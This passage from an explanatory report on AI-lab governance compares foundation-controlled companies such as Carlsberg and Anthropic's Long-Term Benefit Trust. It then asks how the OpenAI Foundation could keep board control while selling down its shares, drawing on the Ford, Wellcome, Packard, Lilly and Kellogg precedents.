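The Chouinards and their advisers control the trust. The family had given up profit for environmental causes for decades while it owned the whole company, so Patagonia's present behavior is weak evidence of what happens when the people with voting control have no financial interest. Its behavior will be better evidence once the trustees are people who never knew the founder.

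### Carlsberg's smaller stake

The Carlsberg Foundation, which the Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen created in 1876 to support science, reduced its share of the company but kept control. Its charter used to require it to own a majority of the brewery's capital, so whenever Carlsberg sold new shares, the foundation had to buy enough of them to keep that majority. This limited how much the company could raise.

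In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter to require it to hold only a quarter of Carlsberg's capital and 51 percent of the votes. It could do this because Carlsberg's A shares have ten times as many votes as its B shares. A year later Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner, mainly to pay for its part of Scottish & Newcastle, a British brewer it bought with Heineken. The foundation now has roughly 30 percent of the capital and about three-quarters of the votes.

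Since the change, the foundation loses about 30 cents of every dollar the company gives up, down from more than 50. It therefore loses less when the company shows restraint, but also when a risky investment fails. The takeover gave Carlsberg sole control of Baltika, Russia's largest brewer, but in 2023 the Russian government took that control away. One bad investment doesn't discredit the design, but a controlling owner with a smaller stake has less reason to avoid a gamble.

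### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave some of its votes early on to people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested" members who would eventually choose most of the board. Their power comes from a class of stock called Class T, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In an online discussion of whether the Trust had any real influence, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that directors it appointed became a majority in April 2026.

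The prospectus for the November 2026 listing added several more classes. The table is based on Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | Negligible |
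| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| N | The Public Benefit Fund, Google and Amazon | Few or none | Yes |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class F separates the founders' votes from their wealth. Their 1.7 billion ordinary shares are roughly 13 percent of the company, based on the share count implied by the price range in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Class E similarly lets employees promise their shares to charity and keep a say in major decisions. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

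The Trust's majority on the board probably depends on the founders' consent. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control.

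The founders may also be able to abolish the Trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a copy of an NPR article, reports that this would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. Requiring all seven protects the Trust, because any one founder could block its abolition. The danger predates the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that the original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

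Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. Together, these groups could overrule the trustees, who have no stake in the company. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees together held about $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in the share price, but they could still want more money for the causes they support.

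### A fund with money and no votes

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund will receive 5 percent of the company's shares. If the board approves, it can receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the first 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion.

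The fund's growth depends on how Anthropic defines the steps. If each step is 50 percent above the last, a tenfold rise in the company's value would produce five steps and take the fund to 15 percent of the company. If each step is half the original baseline, the same rise would produce 18 steps and take it to 41 percent. Either way, the fund would grow after much smaller rises in value than OpenAI's warrant requires, since the warrant pays nothing until the share price has risen more than tenfold. The fund's stake would also jump in value at each step. With a baseline of $1.5 trillion, it would go from about $113 billion to $158 billion when the company reached $2.25 trillion.

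A board that controlled both the fund and the release of models might be tempted to rush a release when the company was close to a step. Anthropic's fund can't vote its shares, and the trustees gain nothing when it grows. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so it is less independent than Bosch's charity or Patagonia's nonprofit. Directors who decide how many shares the fund receives may come to see its giving as a company achievement and want to protect that giving.

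Anthropic's directors also have more legal freedom than OpenAI's to act on such a wish. They have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, and accounts of the prospectus mention no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly." The listing is too recent for that test to have happened.

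### Could the OpenAI Foundation keep control without its shares?

Control of a company can probably be separated from a financial interest in it. Anthropic's Class N stock gives holders a financial interest but few or no votes. OpenAI's Class N stock, which is unrelated, carries the power to choose directors. The memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office makes this power depend on holding Class N stock and sets no minimum for the Foundation's ordinary shares. The main Tata trusts lose some of their special rights if the Tata charities' combined holding falls below 40 percent. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation or related contracts could contain a similar threshold, so the Foundation would need to check them before a large sale.

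Other shareholders can't vote away the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. The Foundation must approve any change to the company's certificate or bylaws that would hurt Class N stock disproportionately, as well as changes to the company's governance guidelines. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to give California 21 days' notice of a sale of ordinary shares, although general charity law might require notice if the Foundation sold nearly all its assets.

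Selling shares would make the Foundation's appointees easier to remove under the two-thirds rule, which Not For Private Gain traces to the company's certificate. If the Foundation holds a fraction f of the votes and opposes a removal, the removal needs a fraction (2/3) / (1 − f) of the other votes.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| More than 33.3% | Removal is impossible |
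| 22% | 85% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% |
| None | 67% |

Even with no ordinary shares, the Foundation would have more power over the board than investors. Investors can dismiss at most a third of the directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose all the replacements. The threat of dismissal might still make directors more timid about voting to delay a model, so keeping a small block of shares has some value for safety.

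The Foundation could instead copy Bosch by giving its Class N stock to a new body and keeping the ordinary shares. The people who decide about delays would then no longer also have to worry about the endowment. But the transfer would presumably count as a change of control, and the agreement with California binds the Foundation, not a new holder of the stock. The attorneys general could lose much of their authority over OpenAI unless the new holder were also a charity with the same mission and accepted the same terms. Selling ordinary shares reduces the conflict without this risk.

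### Would an overseer with nothing at stake do its job?

Someone who gains nothing from a company's success may not bother to study it. Danish foundation directors receive small fixed fees, yet their companies perform about as well as others, which makes this less worrying. Judges also decide cases without owning part of either party. But Danish directors can look at profits and judges get evidence from opposing lawyers, whereas a trustee who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs staff and access to the company's tests. The California memorandum partly provides for this by entitling the chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to everything the company's board regularly receives, plus any other safety information the board is given.

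Overseers can also be captured, meaning they come to share the managers' views. They may value their access and friendships, or hope to keep their seats. Bosch shows that insiders can easily fill a body with no money at stake. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Trust looks suited to general corporate governance but not to AI safety. Giving trustees shares would be a poor solution because it would add a financial reason to side with the managers. Choosing trustees from outside the company's circle and limiting their terms would do more to prevent capture.

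The hardest objection to answer is that managers and employees will ignore such an overseer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, noted that the Trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily decisions (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). OpenAI's own history is more worrying. In November 2023 the nonprofit had full legal control of the company but, by Not For Private Gain's account, only about 2 percent of its equity, along with the right to profits above the investors' caps. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman that month, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

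Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back. A larger stake for the nonprofit wouldn't have changed that. The board had also given the staff little explanation, had no powerful allies, and had used its most drastic power. Stopping a single release is easier to defend, because employees have to wait but don't have to choose between their board and their chief executive. Neither of the Safety and Security Committee's two formal requests for a delay led to a comparable revolt.

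## How have charities sold down a single-company endowment, and could the OpenAI Foundation?

Charities that sold down a single-company endowment usually did so in stages. The Wellcome Trust took nine years and the Ford Foundation took 18. The OpenAI Foundation could probably do the same once the company's shares trade publicly, but it has not announced a plan to do so. Even if it sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year and saved all the proceeds, more than half of its endowment would still be in OpenAI after ten years, unless the share price fell.

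| Charity | What it owned | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Nearly nine-tenths of Ford Motor Company | Sold 22% of its shares in 1956 and the last of them in 1974 | Full independence from the company |
| Wellcome Trust | All of the drugmaker Wellcome | Sold in 1986, 1992 and 1995 | Assets of £12 billion by 1999 |
| Packard Foundation | About 10% of Hewlett-Packard | Kept most of its shares | Assets fell from about $13 billion to under $5 billion in three years |
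| Lilly Endowment | About 10% of Eli Lilly | Kept most of its shares | Assets grew from about $20 billion to about $80 billion in four years |
| W.K. Kellogg Foundation | About 15% of Kellanova, and shares in WK Kellogg Co | Sold gradually, then accepted two takeovers in 2025 | Cash in place of its remaining shares |

### Ford: 18 years of sales

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. It became the largest foundation in the world after the two men left it most of their shares. Those 3.1 million shares were nonvoting, and the family held all the votes. The foundation wanted to diversify, but the New York Stock Exchange did not list nonvoting common stock, as Time's *Ford Stock for Sale* explained. Giving the buyers votes would end the family's complete control.

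The family therefore had to agree. Its adviser, the Goldman Sachs banker Sidney Weinberg, submitted more than 50 plans before the two sides settled (Financial History (2017)). The family gave up 60 percent of the votes in return for an extra 1.74 percent of the company, worth nearly $60 million when the shares went on sale (Financial History (2017)). Most of that came at the foundation's expense, because the foundation owned most of the stock.

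Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported that the Ford Foundation would begin by selling nearly seven million shares, about 15 percent of its holding after a share split. In January 1956 it sold 10.2 million instead, at $64.50 each. The sale raised $657.9 million and was the largest sale of common stock up to that time, according to Goldman Sachs.

The Ford Foundation had already promised about $500 million to private colleges, hospitals and medical schools, so it soon paid out most of the money. Almost all its remaining assets were Ford shares. The first sale allowed it to give much more, but it did not get rid of the last shares until 1974. Its broad portfolio did not protect it from the general fall in American share prices in 1973 and 1974, and its trustees decided to cut spending by about half.

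The Ford Foundation never controlled Ford, so it gave up no power over the company by selling. The OpenAI Foundation could probably also sell without losing control, because it would keep its Class N stock.

### Wellcome: three sales in nine years

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, did give up control. For 50 years after Sir Henry Wellcome died in 1936, it owned all of his drug company and no other asset, according to The Independent. In the 1980s its trustees grew more worried about this concentration. They listed the company on the stock market in February 1986 and sold 21 percent of the shares.

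That sale hardly reduced the Trust's dependence. The company did so well that by 1992 it made up about 95 percent of the Trust's income-producing assets, according to Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust International Share Offer Dossier*. The Trust needed the High Court's permission to sell many more shares, and in May 1992 the court allowed it to sell up to 417 million, reducing its stake from 73.6 to 25 percent (The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992)).

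The Trust sold far fewer. The July sale raised £2.3 billion, and in 1995 the Trust still owned 39.5 percent of the company. If it sold nothing in between, these figures imply a sale of about 290 million shares at a little under £8 each. Wellcome's shares had peaked at £11.58 in February 1992, so the Trust received roughly a third less per share than it would have then. The size of the sale may have pushed the price down, but drug shares had also been falling.

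The Trust sold its remaining stake through a takeover. In January 1995 the rival drugmaker Glaxo bid £8.9 billion for Wellcome, 49 percent more than its market value, and the Trust agreed to accept for its whole stake if the court approved (The Pharma Letter's *Glaxo bids L8.9 billion to take over Wellcome*). The premium was worth over £1.1 billion to the Trust, which would have been hard for a charity's trustees to refuse. Wellcome's board opposed the bid, according to *The Sale of Wellcome plc (A)* (Bagley and Khanna, 1995). The Independent reported that Wellcome's executives were especially annoyed because they had worked hard to make the Trust's 1992 sale succeed. Glaxo later closed Wellcome's main British research site.

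*A Wellcome injection of funds* (Wilkie, 1995) put the Trust's value at £6.8 billion after the deal. By 1999 the Trust had £12 billion, was spending £400 million a year and held only 4.7 percent of the merged company, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*. Wellcome Collection says the endowment grew by an average of 14 percent a year after the 1986 listing. Diversification doesn't account for all of that growth, because much of it came from Wellcome's own shares before the Trust sold them, and the late 1990s were good years for almost any investor.

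### Packard and Lilly: two charities that held on

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation suffered the kind of loss the Wellcome trustees feared. Most of its money was in the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), which David Packard had co-founded, and in Agilent, which HP had spun off. Technology shares collapsed after 2000, and the foundation's assets fell from about $13 billion at the end of 1999 to less than $5 billion three years later. It cut its annual grants from roughly $600 million to about $200 million and laid off staff. Charities that relied on its grants lost funding when other donors were also poorer.

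The Lilly Endowment, founded in Indiana in 1937 by the family behind the drugmaker Eli Lilly, had the opposite experience. Its assets roughly quadrupled between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024 because investors expected huge sales of Lilly's diabetes and weight-loss drugs. If it had moved everything into an American stock index fund in 2020, its investments would have grown by less than 60 percent before dividends. The New York Times article reproduced by Slashdot lists the endowment among the country's biggest private foundations.

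Neither board could have known which outcome it would get, so Lilly's result is weak evidence for keeping the shares. It probably also gets too much attention, because charities whose companies fail shrink or disappear. Packard's loss is better evidence for selling, because cutting grants by two-thirds does harm that a later recovery in the share price may not undo.

### The Compaq merger

The Packard Foundation's dependence on HP did give it a reason to challenge the company's managers. In September 2001 HP's chief executive, Carly Fiorina, announced a plan to buy Compaq, another computer maker. Walter Hewlett, a son of HP co-founder William Hewlett, sat on HP's board and chaired the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. In November he announced that he, his family's trust and the Hewlett Foundation would vote against the merger. The Packard Foundation hired its own consultants and came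 out against the merger in December.

The two families and their foundations had about 18 percent of the shares. They lost in March 2002, when shareholders approved the merger by roughly 51 to 49 percent. The close result shows that charities can seriously challenge a large company's managers without controlling the company.

But the foundations opposed the merger because they thought it would make HP a worse investment. Many other shareholders agreed, and HP's shares fell nearly a fifth on the first trading day after the announcement. The foundations were protecting their endowments, so the case doesn't show that they would have voted for something that lowered the share price.

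### Kellogg: an exit on the bidders' timetable

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation gave up its last shares in its founder's company because of two takeovers. In 2023 the cereal maker Kellogg split into Kellanova, which sold snacks, and WK Kellogg Co, which sold cereal in North America. The Italian confectioner Ferrero bought WK Kellogg Co in September 2025 for $23 a share, and the American food company Mars bought Kellanova that December for $83.50 a share, both in cash. The foundation's trust had promised in advance to vote for both deals.

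When Mars made its offer in 2024, the trust's Kellanova shares were worth roughly $4 billion. The takeovers ended the trust's dependence on cereal and snacks, and any influence it had over either business. Selling to a bidder usually brings a higher price than selling on the market, but a charity can't choose when a bidder will appear. The OpenAI Foundation has even less reason to wait for one, because a takeover could end the control over safety that it most needs to keep.

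### The price of selling

A charity that sells shares gives up any later rise in their price. OpenAI employees may already have missed one after selling the company about $7 billion of shares in an August 2026 buyback, which CTech reported. By November, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion. At that price, the shares they sold would have been worth over $3 billion more. A cautious charity should accept that risk, because the price could equally have fallen.

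A large sale can also lower the price, either because buyers have to absorb so many shares at once or because they take the sale as bad news. In 1972, Myron Scholes tried to separate these two causes by studying large sales of existing shares. Prices fell by about 2 percent on average. The size of the sale made little difference, but prices fell further when the seller was a company or one of its insiders, which suggests that buyers worried mainly about what the seller knew.

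That would be a problem for the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's whole board. If it suddenly sold a large block, investors could reasonably ask whether its directors had learned of a failed training run or a dangerous new model. A 2 percent fall would reduce the value of its stake by $5.5 billion. But the sale would give the foundation money that doesn't depend on OpenAI and leave it with less to lose from a decision to slow the company.

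### Could the OpenAI Foundation sell?

The memorandum with the California Attorney General contains no limit on selling ordinary shares. Private companies often restrict share transfers through their bylaws or agreements with shareholders, for example by giving existing investors the right to buy them first. OpenAI may have such restrictions, but it has not published the relevant documents. If OpenAI went public, the underwriters would probably ask the Foundation not to sell for about six months.

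American securities law would then limit the Foundation's routine sales, because the Foundation controls the company. Under the usual exemption, Rule 144, it could sell up to 1 percent of the company's shares every three months, or more if trading is heavy. Over a year that comes to 4 percent of the company, nearly a fifth of the Foundation's stake. It could sell more through an offering registered with the regulator. Demand is unlikely to limit sales much. Anthropic's listing in November raised about $107 billion, according to trend's *OpenAI verfehlt interne Umsatzziele deutlich*. Five percent of the Foundation's stake is worth about an eighth of that.

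The Foundation will have to wait for the listing, though. Dina cited a person who said the new private funding could let OpenAI postpone it by one or two quarters. Before then, the Foundation's easiest option would be to sell shares back to the company. Most of its directors would be on both sides of that deal, so the price would need an independent check. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to help analyze the recapitalization, according to Delaware News (2025), but neither restructuring agreement requires a similar review of later share sales.

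There is no public record of the Foundation selling any shares, though a small private sale could explain the cash behind its 2026 grants. It has not published a diversification policy. In December its spokesperson said only that the holding would be used to support the mission (TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*), which could mean either selling or keeping it.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts. The coalition may find Taylor hard to persuade, because he has described the Foundation's link to the company's success as an advantage. The Foundation also has no obvious person to run a sale, since it still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain did not know whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers.

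### Selling 5 percent a year

Suppose the Foundation starts with $275 billion of shares and sells 5 percent of whatever remains at the end of each year. After ten years it has 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of its original shares. If the share price grows at a rate g, the value left in OpenAI is

$275 billion × 0.95¹⁰ × (1 + g)¹⁰

The table assumes that the Foundation earns 6 percent a year on the proceeds it keeps. It leaves out the warrant.

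| Yearly change in OpenAI's share price | OpenAI shares left after ten years | Share of endowment in OpenAI if it saves all the proceeds | Share if it gives half away each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | $57 billion | 38% | 55% |
| 0% | $165 billion | 52% | 69% |
| 6% | $295 billion | 60% | 75% |
| 12% | $511 billion | 66% | 79% |
| 20% | $1,019 billion | 72% | 84% |

The plan reduces the Foundation's dependence less if the company is more successful, a problem the Wellcome Trust had between 1986 and 1992. At 12 percent growth, the remaining shares would be worth nearly twice as much as the whole stake is now. A 5 percent fall in their value would then cost the Foundation about $26 billion, compared with $13.8 billion today, though the larger loss would be a smaller part of its wealth.

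The last column shows a conflict between giving and diversifying. If the Foundation gave away all the proceeds, its entire endowment would still be in OpenAI after ten years, however many shares it had sold. Giving away half of the first year's proceeds would mean grants of about $7 billion, several times what it committed in 2026. Critics who want both much larger grants and a safer endowment are asking for two uses of the same money, so the Foundation would have to sell faster to satisfy them.

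Saving the proceeds would also make the public support test harder to pass. In the table's second row, the Foundation ends up with about $149 billion in other investments. If those paid dividends of 1.3 percent, it would receive about $1.9 billion a year and need almost $1 billion a year in public gifts to pass. The Foundation could instead choose investments that pay no income, or give the proceeds to a separate charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts a precedent for the second option from California in the 1990s, when regulators let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after their charitable assets had gone to independent foundations.

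### The warrant stays

If the Foundation sold ordinary shares, it would still hold the warrant, which would become a larger part of its remaining interest in OpenAI. When the share price rises slightly, the warrant now adds 22 to 47 percent to the Foundation's gain on its shares. If the Foundation sold 40 percent of those shares, the warrant would add 37 to 78 percent. The value of its interest would then depend more on OpenAI being extremely successful than it does now.

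The warrant would also make the plan less effective. If OpenAI's share price grew by 12 percent a year for ten years, a warrant covering 9.5 percent of the company would be worth about $115 billion, using the earlier method and assuming 60 percent volatility. Counting it would raise the Foundation's dependence on OpenAI from 66 to about 70 percent.

The Foundation could ask the company to exchange the warrant for cash or ordinary shares, which it could then sell. The warrant's terms may not allow this, and the two sides would find it hard to agree on a price because the warrant's value depends so much on assumptions.

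### When selling makes the price matter more

Regular sales would give the Foundation more reason to worry about a temporary fall in the share price. At November's valuation, it would sell about $13.8 billion of shares in the first year of the 5 percent plan. Suppose a safety delay lowers the price by 5 percent for three months before the price recovers. If the Foundation sells evenly through the year, the delay costs it about $170 million. If it sells all of that year's shares during those three months, the delay costs it about $690 million.

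A single large offering would be worse. If the Foundation followed Ford's example and sold a fifth of its stake when OpenAI listed, it would be selling $55 billion of shares, and the same dip would cost it $2.75 billion. Its directors would know the date months ahead. If the safety staff raised a warning in the weeks before the listing, a delay would cost the charity more than at any other time, and directors who also sat on the company's board would face pressure from the underwriters too. The mission-only rule should keep them from considering the money, but it would be wiser not to expose them to that pressure.

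Selling slowly therefore reduces the near-term pressure but prolongs the dependence. The slow plan is still better for safety than a single offering, because $170 million is much less than the $13.8 billion that a permanent 5 percent fall would cost the Foundation now.

### A fixed schedule or an independent trustee?

A fixed schedule would set the number of shares and the dates of sale long in advance. Investors would learn nothing about the company from each sale, so the bad-news effect that Scholes found should be small. A schedule would also help the Foundation comply with insider trading law. Its directors will often know about unreleased models, accidents and possible delays that the public doesn't know about, and selling on the basis of that knowledge would be illegal. Rule 10b5-1 protects sellers who adopt a written plan in good faith when they have no inside information and then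 follow it without changes.

The drawback is that the Foundation would have to sell in bad years too. If OpenAI's shares lost 70 percent of their value and then recovered, the Foundation would miss the recovery on the shares it sold at the bottom. Selling a constant percentage of the remaining shares limits that loss, because the Foundation would still own most of its shares when the price recovered. The Packard Foundation would have been much better off with such a schedule in the late 1990s, when it could have sold at very high prices.

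An independent trustee would instead decide when to sell, without consulting the Foundation's directors. It could wait out a panic, negotiate with a large buyer or speed up if OpenAI's shares looked overpriced. Unlike with a public schedule, the people deciding whether to delay a model wouldn't know when the next sale was due. But a trustee judged on the price it gets may keep waiting for a better one. The trustee could also give in to pressure from the company, which would prefer its largest charitable shareholder not to sell.

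The schedule suits the OpenAI Foundation better, because the main worry is that people close to the company will keep finding reasons to delay selling. A trustee could still carry out the sales and choose the days within each quarter. The California HealthCare Foundation, created in one of the insurance conversions, used a similar combination. It received about 80 percent of the insurer WellPoint in 1996 and had to sell down its holding within set periods, while a voting trust limited its influence over the company.

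The California HealthCare Foundation could not change those terms on its own. The OpenAI Foundation's board could cancel a sales schedule it had adopted voluntarily, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did when it suspended its own governance principles. An agreement with the attorneys general would make that harder, especially if the OpenAI Foundation needed their consent to suspend sales.
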